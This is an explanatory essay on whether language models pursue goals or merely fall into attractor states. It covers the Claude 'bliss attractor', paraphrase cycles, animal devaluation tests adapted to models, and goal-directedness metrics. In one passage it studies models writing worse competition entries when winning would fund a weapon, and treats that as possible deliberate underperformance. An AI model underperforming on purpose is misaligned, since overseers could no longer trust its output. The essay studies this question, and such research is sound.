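In June 2025, Scott Alexander proposed an explanation of attractors in which the model isn't aiming for them. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* describes how people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the result, and so on. After many rounds the people in the picture had turned into grotesque racial caricatures, and with enough rounds everything else had disappeared. Alexander suggests that the model has a very slight tendency to add diversity to its pictures, too small to notice in one of them, and that each copy adds a little more.

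He thinks the same thing happens when Claude talks to itself. Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and a character with those traits is, in his words, "kind of a hippie". This agrees with the persona selection model, in which training selects a whole character, including its other traits. The tendency doesn't show when someone asks Claude about flatworm genetics. But when two copies talk to each other without a set subject, each replies to a message that already shows the tendency.

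We can see how this works with a little arithmetic. Suppose that each reply keeps 90% of the spiritual tone of the message before it and adds one unit of its own. If the tone is x, the next message has

x′ = 0.9x + 1

Starting from a neutral message, the tone rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and levels off at 10, where the tenth lost at each step equals the unit added. It levels off there from any other starting point too, and climbs back if somebody interrupts with a neutral remark. This is an attractor, and it would pass Flint's test for an optimising system in the weak way that a ball in a valley does. But 10 appears nowhere in the rule, and no step depends on where the sequence will end up.

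The same rule suggests why ordinary conversations rarely end in bliss. Because a user keeps bringing in new material, each reply might keep only half of the earlier tone, which would then level off at 2. The rule may also explain why two copies of a model nearly always went to the same extreme, which surprised Fish, although their going to an extreme did not. If each reply adds one unit of two traits but keeps 95% of the first and 90% of the second, the first levels off at 20 and the second at 10. Fish had guessed something similar, that many tendencies are present and one is "subtly stronger" than the others.

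#### The order of the stages

Bowman thought Alexander's explanation was "about right". Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other, the conversations should become more and more manic, but they calm down and end in near silence. Fish agreed that a simple extrapolation fails. If talk of consciousness were being reinforced, the philosophy should keep getting deeper, but the conversations pass through distinct phases.

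A single number that rises and levels off can't produce a sequence of phases. To get one, several properties of the text would have to change at different speeds. A post called *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* proposes four that might increase with each message:

- simplicity, because as the two sides come to agree there is less left to say;
- reference to the conversation itself;
- confidence;
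- how hard the message is to contradict.

"Everything is one" scores well on all four. It is short, sounds certain and gives the other side nothing to disagree with. The post's author thought some dynamic of this kind was the most likely explanation. Simplicity could account for the quiet ending, since the simplest message is an empty one. But a list of candidate factors with no measurements can fit almost any ending, and the post doesn't predict the order of the stages.

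*The bliss attractor as entropy minimum* predicts that token entropy falls steadily over these conversations, which could be measured. A steady fall would help explain why the conversations are hard to leave. It wouldn't show whether the model is drifting into the attractor or steering towards it, because we would expect the same fall in either case.

Ko and Geiping have evidence that feedback amplifies some tendencies but not others. In their debates, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1, and direct rebuttals became much rarer, even though the two sides had instructions to disagree. This fits a slight agreeableness that builds up. But when two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their stated opinions settled at a level typical of that model and did not grow more extreme. The arithmetic above allows for both results,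 because a tendency can settle at a moderate level if the replies don't preserve it well. So we have to run the conversations to find out which tendencies build up.

#### Two-step cycles

Alexander's pictures show an attractor that nobody would want. Ko and Geiping describe a purer example, which Wang, Li and colleagues reported in 2025. They had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, over and over. The text settled into a stable cycle of two versions, each leading to the other, instead of drifting further from the original. Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-token prediction reinforcing itself.

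If a model always gives the same paraphrase for the same text, and text length is limited, repeated paraphrasing must eventually cycle. There are only finitely many possible texts, so the sequence must return to one it has already visited, and from there it repeats forever. The only surprise is that the cycle is so short. One possible reason is that the easiest way to paraphrase a sentence in its most natural wording is to use its second most natural wording, and vice versa.

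Alternating between two sentences has no obvious benefit to the model, and it isn't a particularly good way to do the task if someone who asks for a tenth paraphrase wants something new. Yet the cycle is stable and different starting points lead to it, the same features that made text-davinci-002's attractors look purposeful. Tacheny extended this work to instructions that ask a model to negate a text, and found that the wording of the instruction strongly affected whether the sequence settled on a few texts or kept producing new ones. So a person can create or remove an attractor by rewording a prompt, without changing the model.

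### Whether the model wants to get there

The post that proposed the four properties ranks two further explanations lower. The first is that models prefer the bliss state, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A chatbot usually prefers to help people, so with no person in the conversation it might turn to whatever else satisfies it. The second is that bliss is a breakdown. Two identical copies might lose track of which is which, limited memory might favour language that needs little context, or unanswerable questions about AI consciousness might push the model towards mysticism.

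The breakdown explanation fits the OLMo copies that repeated themselves halfway through fine-tuning. A reader of the survey measured how compressible each conversation was, and noted that OLMo and Arcee's models fell into word-for-word repetition much more than the others. The researcher replied that models with less post-training seemed to repeat themselves more, but hadn't measured this. Copies confusing their identities can't explain all of the breakdown, because Claude Sonnet and Grok, two different models, also settled into near silence together. Claude Mythos Preview's loops were coherent and don't look much like a breakdown.

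A commenter on the post supported the preference explanation by citing Anthropic's own follow-up, in which researchers showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts and asked what it made of them. Claude described the conversations as positive and joyous, if they involved any experience at all, and thought they should continue. The commenter took this as close to proof. The post's author replied that describing a state as joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it, and expected Claude to describe many other conversations the same way.

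Anthropic's data support the author's point. The company screened 250,000 conversations from early testing and found 1,787 in which the model showed signs of extreme happiness. Some of these were about consciousness, but others were about fixing software or writing stories together. If expressions of joy showed what a model was trying to reach, conversations between two copies of Claude should sometimes end in debugging a program.

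A model's account of its own state also depends on the question. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 long conversations and asked after each which part of it felt most alive. The answers fell into five clusters. A simple classifier predicted the cluster from the conversation with a kappa score of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A commenter suspected that the unusual question produced the clusters, and proposed checking whether they survived a plainer one. Until someone does that, the clusters may only reflect how the model answers a question about feelings.

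The post also cites the model's choices, which are better evidence than descriptions. In another experiment, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and let it do the one it preferred. One of its favourites was writing a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas. The post's objection is that if free conversations followed the model's preferences, we would expect them to end in plans for water filters rather than in bliss. A supporter could answer that nobody in the conversation needs a water filter, but would still have to explain why helping an absent person loses its appeal while bliss gains it, which the task experiment does not explain.

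#### Conversations that the model could leave

The most direct evidence on preference comes from a change Anthropic made to the set-up. When the researchers let the two instances end the conversation, the instances did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically brought the conversation to a natural close before any spiritual language, emojis or silence appeared. In the Asterisk interview, Fish said this had several possible explanations, one being that the models don't want to enter the blissful state and only do so because the conversation continues. He added that most people don't pursue blissful states either, although some claim to have reached them.

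The model's leaving at turn seven counts against the idea that it is steering towards the bliss state, at least as a strong and consistent aim. If it can foresee that the conversation is heading there, leaving is a strange choice, because it gives up the state it wants. If it can't foresee this, it isn't choosing its replies because they lead to bliss.

This argument is not conclusive. The model might want bliss a little and a tidy ending more. Mentioning a way to end the conversation could also make ending it the expected thing to do, so a habit of saying goodbye when the subject runs out might have overridden a preference. But the ability to leave did reveal something like preferences in another experiment, where a Claude-based auditor played 850 simulated users. The model ended conversations early most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content, and least often when they wanted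 help with code or an explanation of a concept. Whether it left therefore depended on what was happening in the conversation, and it did leave conversations that were heading towards bliss.

The exit may matter for a different reason, which is that without one the software keeps prompting the models for messages after they have said goodbye. Bowman described the usual order of events: the models discuss a topic, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude, and then move into bliss. A person would end the conversation at the stopping point. The 2026 survey also found prolonged farewells. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 and its copy wished each other well and then exchanged several blank messages, until one of them wrote that the silence had become part of the loop.

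Some of these models may have been trying to stop. Sending an empty message is the closest a model can come to ending a conversation it has no way to leave. When the researcher in the survey told one copy of Claude to play a human user, it wrote that it was closing its laptop. On this reading, the model steers towards the end of the conversation and writes the spiritual language on the way. This fits the finding that bliss mostly vanished when the models could leave. Drift also fits that finding, because seven turns are too few for much to build up. In the arithmetic with 90% retention, seven replies take the tone only about halfway to its final level.

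## Tests that separate a fixed habit from a pursued outcome

In 1890 the psychologist William James described a way to distinguish being pulled toward something from pursuing it. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if somebody builds a wall there, he soon climbs it or finds another way. The filings reach the magnet only if their fixed path happens to be clear, whereas Romeo changes his path to reach the same end.

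Without the card or the wall, nobody could tell the two apart by watching. A transcript in which a model reaches its usual ending has the same limitation. Letting two copies of Claude leave their conversation was more informative than another transcript of the bliss state, because it changed their situation.

James also described an experiment on a decapitated frog. When the experimenters put acid on its right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot, and when they cut off that foot, it often used the left one. Two writers of the time concluded that even a spinal cord acts for a purpose, because a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as the trigger for a gun's right barrel never fires the left one. But the frog might have a second reflex for the same spot. Finding a way around an obstacle is good evidence of a goal only if nothing has prepared the system for that obstacle.

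### Devaluing the outcome

Animal psychologists also test whether behaviour depends on how much the animal values the outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then used illness to give some of the rats an aversion to the lever food and the others an aversion to the second food. Afterwards, they returned all the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered food.

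The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the others, and the same thing happened in a second experiment. Illness alone did not explain the drop, because the comparison rats had also been made ill, and in later tests the two aversions were about equally strong. The illness had not taught the rats anything about the lever, so they must have connected pressing with that particular food. The test had to take place without food, because a rat that pressed and received something disgusting would have had a new reason to stop.

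Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines in such a test, and a habit if the cue keeps triggering it after the outcome has lost its value. Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe how extensively trained rats can keep pressing for food they no longer want. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points to many experiments in which actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training, including one where rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. According to Molinero and colleagues, only one devaluation study in people had produced habits through extra practice.

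An overtrained rat first pressed the lever because of the food, but that doesn't explain why it presses the lever now. Similarly, the fact that a tuned model's favourite answer once earned a high reward doesn't explain why the model gives that answer now.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A second method leaves the outcome as attractive as before but makes the action pointless. In the typical design, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter starts giving it the same food regardless of what it does. The animal presses less. Psychologists call this contingency degradation and measure the link with

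ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Molinero and colleagues used a version in which pressing a key became less likely to earn coins than waiting. Over three days, 50 students pressed keys to earn coins. Each key went with a shape on the screen, and the students practised with one shape four times as much as with another. During practice, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but waiting earned them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3.

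The students had been pressing at about 90% of opportunities. In the test this fell to 38% for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other, so the extra practice made no difference. Two further experiments found the same. Individual results varied a good deal, because students differed widely in whether they thought pressing now helped or hurt.

Both kinds of experiment change one term in a simple expression for what an action is worth:

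gain from acting = ΔP × v − c

Here v is how much better it is to have the outcome than not to have it, and c is the cost of the action. Devaluation lowers v, and contingency degradation lowers ΔP. A goal-directed agent that notices either change should respond to it. A habit depends on the cue, which neither change affects.

### Six tests for a language model

The shop's chatbot that ends every message with a discount shows how these designs carry over. Suppose we want to know whether it makes the offers in order to earn the shop money. Researchers could make any of six changes:

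- Make the outcome worse while keeping the cue. The shop now loses money on every discounted sale, but customers write the same messages as before. A chatbot that is after the money should stop offering.
- Cut the link between output and outcome. Customers buy just as often without an offer, so ΔP is zero and the offers only reduce the price.
- Block the usual route. The website rejects all discount codes. A goal-directed chatbot should try something else, such as free delivery, while one with a habit would go on sending codes that don't work.
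- Let the outcome occur without the model's help. The customer has already paid when the chat begins, which leaves nothing for an offer to achieve.
- Offer a cheap way to stay or leave. If the chatbot can end the chat at no cost, we would expect it to stay while a sale is possible and leave once it isn't.
- Make the outcome costly. If each offer requires a long form, the chatbot should fill it in to sell a piano but perhaps not to sell a pencil.

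These expectations assume that the chatbot can detect the change. They also depend on naming the goal before seeing the result.

Adams and Dickinson withheld the food during the test because a rat can learn while being tested. A released model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but it can still learn from earlier parts of a conversation. So the first reply after the change is the closest equivalent to a rat pressing a lever that gives no food.

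A more serious difference is that a language model reads the message that changes the outcome's value. A message saying that sales now lose money also changes the text the model is continuing, and a model that only predicts sales chats would expect fewer offers after it. To avoid this problem, researchers could follow Adams and Dickinson more closely by training one copy of the model on business reports in which discounted sales ruin shops and another on reports in which late deliveries ruin them, with no sales chats in either set. Both copies would then talk to the same customers.

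If only the first copy made fewer offers, its behaviour would depend on what it knew about the outcome. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because even an agent that planned every move might treat the reports and the chats as unrelated, much as a rat might not connect the cage where it fell ill with the chamber where it pressed the lever.

### The four cases

The table applies one or two of these tests to each of the four best-known examples of narrowing. The entries are predicted results for three kinds of model: a sharpened predictor that puts more weight on a few outputs, a model that predicts what one character would say, and a policy that seeks the stated goal.

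| Case and test | Sharpened predictor | Predicted character | Goal-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 as a random number: software will show the user 97 whatever the model answers | Answers 97 as before | Gives whatever number that person would give, perhaps still a favourite | If it is after the user seeing 97, has no reason left to choose it |
| "No one answer" template: the user is sitting an exam in which a noncommittal answer earns no marks | Returns to the template while the question looks familiar | A helpful clerk commits to an answer, and a timid one still hedges | If it hedges to avoid complaints, commits, because hedging now causes them |
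| Wedding parties: the opening allows no believable wedding, and readers never see text after a section break | Continues the odd story, or inserts a break if breaks scored well in training | Ends the story as its narrator would | If it is after readers seeing a wedding, avoids the break and finds another way to one |
| Bliss state: either copy can jump straight to a blissful exchange, change the subject or leave | Does whatever usually follows such an offer | Does what a polite and curious person would do, perhaps saying goodbye | If it is after bliss, jumps early and stays, even at a small cost |

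#### The number 97

When the model outputs 97, the outcome is hard to identify, because nothing obvious follows from a user reading the number. If the model could only be pursuing the number itself, the output and the outcome would be the same, and nobody could devalue one without devaluing the other. The software in the table separates the output from the outcome.

Two earlier experiments are relevant, although neither used text-davinci-002. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, GPT-4o mostly switched to another number, whereas we would expect a policy pursuing 42 to try to get it into the reply some other way. West and Potts's games resemble devaluation tests, and the tuned models' persistence in them is what a habit would produce.

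#### The template

The exam must keep the question "Are bugs real?" unchanged and put the marking rule on hedging in a separate note. Any added note might disrupt the model's usual answer, so researchers would also need a comparison note of the same length, such as one saying that the examiner takes off marks for spelling. If both notes changed the answer in the same way, the consequences of hedging would not be the cause. If only the marking rule on hedging changed it, the model would not be giving a fixed response to the question, but it could be either acting on a goal or predicting what a clerk who wants to help would say.

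#### The wedding parties

janus's prediction in *Mysteries of mode collapse* is a version of blocking the usual route. Section breaks should become more common when the opening offers no smooth way to a wedding. This remains a prediction, and a trained response like the frog's possible second reflex could also fulfil it.

Researchers could sharpen the test by stating in the prompt that readers see nothing after a section break. A policy optimizing for readers to see a wedding should then stop using breaks, and might instead have the lone sailor in the story remember his brother's wedding. A model with a learned habit of inserting breaks would keep inserting them.

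Another change could separate weddings from happiness, which the reward model was supposed to measure. Suppose the opening establishes that the bride is marrying under threat. A policy that pursues happy text should avoid the ceremony, while one that pursues weddings should still include it. A model with a habit would probably write a cheerful party that ignored the threat. Researchers outside OpenAI would first have to produce a similar model, perhaps by over-optimising an openly available one against a sentiment score.

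#### The bliss state

Anthropic has tried giving models an easy way to leave the conversation, but the result did not rule out a weak preference for bliss. Offering a shortcut to the blissful state would test for that preference more directly, because a model that pursues bliss should take the shortcut instead of spending thirty turns getting there. Equally easy shortcuts to other subjects would show whether the model just accepts whatever the prompt mentions. Researchers could then add a tradeoff, for example by giving the copies a limited number of messages, so that each blissful message leaves fewer for writing a guide to a water filter.

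### Changing what a model's success would bring

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the experiment closest to devaluation in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven tuned models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of elephants or cockroaches, and worked out how each model ranked the outcomes. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of the choices left out of the calculation.

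The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models, which were not told about the sponsor, compared pairs of entries and judged them.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. However, entries written after the model was told to make its greatest effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without that instruction, and entries from prompts that called the model "world-class"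 instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

These results suggest that a model's stated ranking of outcomes does not motivate it to write well, but they don't show that the models pursue no outcome at all. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiments had learned that pressing brought food, whereas these models' training had never linked good essays to saving elephants. The tests also did not change whatever outcome had shaped the models' essays in training, such as high ratings.

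A null result can also come from a weak manipulation. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits when a procedure fails to make an outcome much less desirable. Zhou and Ackerman checked for this and found that larger gaps between the two outcomes did not produce a larger effect. A reader of their summary, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

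The results for harmful outcomes most resemble a successful devaluation. When winning would fund something like a weapon against an ethnic group, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. A model with the goal of preventing the harm would have reason to write badly. But developers train models to react to such requests, so the mention of a weapon alone may have made the writing worse.

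Contingency degradation could separate these explanations. The prompt would mention the same weapon but say that the sponsor will pay for it whoever wins. A poor essay would then not stop the funding, so a model acting on the consequences should write as well as usual. If the writing were still worse, the mention of the weapon would be the likely cause.

Other researchers have found a closer match between what models report and what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and their ratings correlated strongly with effort and performance. One reply in the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* is that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. According to them, *When Do LLM Preferences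 Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences carried over to their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models value a situation for the outcomes it leads to. In one of its 20 examples, one situation has a 70% chance of a good ending and another has a 20% chance. If only the endings matter, the first should be worth 0.5 × v more, where v is the difference in value between the good ending and the bad one. The preference should disappear if v or the difference in probability falls to zero. The rankings of more capable models fitted this pattern better. But the test measured only stated preferences, and Zhou and Ackerman's results show that these don't always match how much effort a model makes.

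### When the usual route stops working

Changing the route is easier to test in models that act through tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave models several groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without warning. The tool descriptions stayed the same, so a model could discover the change only when its calls began to fail. The main test lasted 90 turns and had three points at which the reliable group could change.

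Some models behaved much like the filings. In many runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro settled on one group early and kept calling it whether or not it still worked. By contrast, GPT-5.5 kept to a single routine in only 9% of the periods after a possible change. When the reliable group was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%.

However, GPT-5.5 often called several groups at once, including the reliable one, so it was not always finding the new route. Calling several groups is sensible when extra calls carry no penalty, but it can succeed without the model detecting any change. Penalizing each call would show whether the model could single out the group that worked.

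In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), a model chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. Usually one planet gave a win 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the odds sometimes reversed or became even. When these changes came in random order, DeepSeek V3.2 took an average of 27 turns after a reversal to stop choosing the planet that had been better. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 took 10 or 11 turns, and people in a comparison group took about three.

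These models received feedback after every choice, so the experiment measured how fast they learned, which a devaluation test is designed to exclude. A slow learner may pursue coins as consistently as a quick one. Persistence also did not always reduce wins. Gemini won 136 times on average and people won 137, partly because a planet that gives coins 80% of the time still produces losses that a player should ignore.

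### Instructions, ability and characters

A model may fail to adapt because it can't, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns against taking such failures to mean the model has no goal. One remedy is to measure the ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes having an ability from using it.

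Ye's results show how an instruction can reveal an ability. Ye told the models to reuse whichever tool had last worked and to switch after a failure, then scored how reliably they called the working group of tools as that group repeatedly changed. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, so both could follow the changes when told to. MiMo V2.5 barely improved, from 0.13 to 0.15, and we can't tell whether it lacked the ability or ignored the instruction.

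The same result shows why researchers should not give such advice during the test. A model that switches tools because the prompt says so is following an instruction, and it could do that without pursuing the outcome. It would be safer to let the model discover the change and then ask it afterwards what had changed, as Molinero and colleagues did when they had students rate whether pressing caused or prevented the coins. A model that noticed the change and carried on anyway would be better evidence of habit than one that never noticed.

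Researchers could also avoid telling the model what to value by using developers' training signals. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes placing a model in a maze containing gold and mould. When the model reaches either one, researchers would adjust its internal activations in the direction that corresponds to a reward or a penalty. They would then test it without any adjustment, reverse the two so that gold brought the penalty, and test it again. Because the reversal would happen in the maze, the model could learn a new route without representing the gold as worse. A design closer to the rat experiments would apply the penalty to gold somewhere else and then return the model to the maze.

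These tests don't show whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is predicting, such as the salesperson who offers discounts to make sales. Researchers can repeat a test with a different speaker, as Marks and colleagues did by having the model continue a user's unfinished message about a coin toss between a harmless task and a harmful one. But their result doesn't rule out Nguyen's explanation that the Assistant's traits leak into the user's words.

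Contingency degradation would help here too. Suppose the unfinished message said that the user would assign both tasks whatever the coin showed, and that the toss only decided which came first. If the preference for the harmless side came from such a leak, much of it should remain. If the policy was using the coin to avoid the harmful task, it would have little to gain from the result, and its tosses should be closer to fair.

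## What measurements of goal-directedness in language models show

Most researchers who measure goal-directedness give a system a task, record what it does, and calculate how much its behaviour looks like an attempt to reach a goal. They don't change what an outcome is worth. These measures have exact definitions, so we can work out what score each would give a model that has merely collapsed onto a few outputs.

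### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when that helps us predict what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming it wants a certain outcome than by guessing at random.

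A system that wants something may still be bad at getting it, so the method considers every level of success the system could reach. For each level, it uses the policy with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond that level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the same exponential form as the best policy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning:

p_β(a | s) = exp( β · u(a, s) ) / Z

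Here u(a, s) is how good the outcome of action a is expected to be in situation s, and Z rescales the probabilities as before. β measures how consistently the system goes after the outcome. At zero it acts at random, and at a negative value it avoids the outcome. If there are n possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

where E is the average over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes in them.

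In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best-fitting value of β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for two options. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

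Suppose the mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. Its behaviour has no entropy, but it finds the cheese only half the time and scores zero for cheese. If we choose "ends up on the left" as the outcome instead, the same mouse scores 0.69.

The score is also zero whenever the system cannot affect the outcome. If the mouse gets cheese whichever way it walks, every action is equally good, and the formula predicts random behaviour at every value of β. MacDermott and colleagues prove this in general.

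No prediction can be more accurate on average than the system's own probabilities, so MEG can't exceed log n minus the entropy of the system's choices. A high score therefore requires fairly low entropy, but low entropy isn't enough, as the mouse that always goes left shows. A system can also score low even if it always succeeds. For example, a courier who picks evenly among the eight good routes out of sixteen scores only 1 bit, as on Yudkowsky's measure, because a random choice would succeed half the time.

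MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the best policy's goal-directedness score for that goal fell. The score stayed high when the method instead searched for the goal that best fit the agent's behavior. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its behavior better.

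For language models, the main difficulty is choosing the outcome. If the outcome is the system's own action, anything that always acts the same way gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. If we suppose that the model with the 70% favourite number wants to write that number, the best-fitting policy matches its behaviour exactly, so its score is just the 3.8 bits of entropy it has lost and adds no new information.

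A better choice of outcome would be something the text causes, such as whether a customer buys. But the method then needs a way to run different policies and see what happens, and the calculation may be impractical in complicated settings. MacDermott and colleagues tried the method only on simulated policies in the cliff world.

### Using the abilities a model has

A low MEG score can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* allows for this by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

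GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the expected result if the model fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, so even a model with weak abilities can score 1.

In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of three, four or five. Block heights varied between 5 and 10 centimetres. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% each time. To estimate R_c, the researchers asked each model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder that made those errors but always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's own towers 16, the model's score would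 be 0.5.

In the second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, it had to build those towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the updates it received contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined building with measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

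Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring were within the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop in measurements.

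The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

These scores concern only the goal stated in the prompt. If a model learned in training to keep its answers short, that aim would conflict with measuring a block ten times and lower its score. A model whose real goal involved weddings could still build good towers and score 1.

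The researchers also tried two simpler measures of persistence: whether a model rebuilt a fallen tower of 15 blocks, and how many times it measured a block when it could stop at any time. Both ranked the models much as the main score did, with a few exceptions. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, and a loop like GPT-2's would also count as determination on the second test. The researchers acknowledge that counting measurements cannot distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

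Persistence is an ambiguous sign of goal-directedness in people as well as in language models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which people collect animals and tend to stay with their current goal long after a better one is available. An ideal player would not persist in this way. Most of the models behaved differently from people, so we can't assume that a model sticks to a goal for the reasons a person does.

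### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, studied both the behaviour and the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. It received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly, and then moved up, down, left or right. The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares a side, with layouts ranging from open floors to loop-free mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

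All of the model's moves were optimal on open grids, compared with 67% in the full mazes. Accuracy also fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. The entropy of the model's moves rose with both grid size and the number of walls.

If entropy reflected how many good options the model had, we would expect it to be higher on an open floor than in a maze without loops. An open floor usually offers many equally short routes, so a perfect player could vary its moves a great deal. A maze without loops has only one shortest route, so a perfect player's moves would have no entropy. GPT-OSS-20B had the same goal in every grid, but its moves varied most where only one was right, so its entropy mostly measured mistakes and uncertainty.

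The researchers calculated entropy from how often the model chose each move over repeated attempts. They didn't use token probabilities, because once the model has finished reasoning, the probability of its chosen move is close to 1. Suppose that from a certain square the model goes up in six attempts out of ten and right in the other four. The token entropy at the final answer would be almost zero each time, but the entropy of the moves across attempts would be 0.97 bits. For any model that reasons before it answers, low entropy at the final token is therefore weak evidence that the model would make the same choice again.

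#### Rotated grids and useless keys

To check whether the model depended on particular layouts, the researchers reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes didn't make the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the results. A model that had memorised certain routes would probably have done worse on the changed grids. However, the test could miss a general preference for one direction if every direction was equally likely to be useful in the original grids, because the preference would then help and hurt as often after the changes as before.

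Another experiment added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key. The model collected that key in 67% of attempts, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% in the same grid without the key.

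The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to take the shortest route doesn't always override this. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained how keys open doors even when there was no door. Going for a key that has no use looks like a habit, but a real but minor goal of collecting keys would produce the same moves. In 83% of the attempts without a door, the model left the key alone, so it mostly followed the goal it had been given.

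#### Maps and plans inside the model

A player that misreads the grid can make wrong moves even when it is trying to reach the goal. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually located the player and the goal to within two steps but was poor at finding walls.

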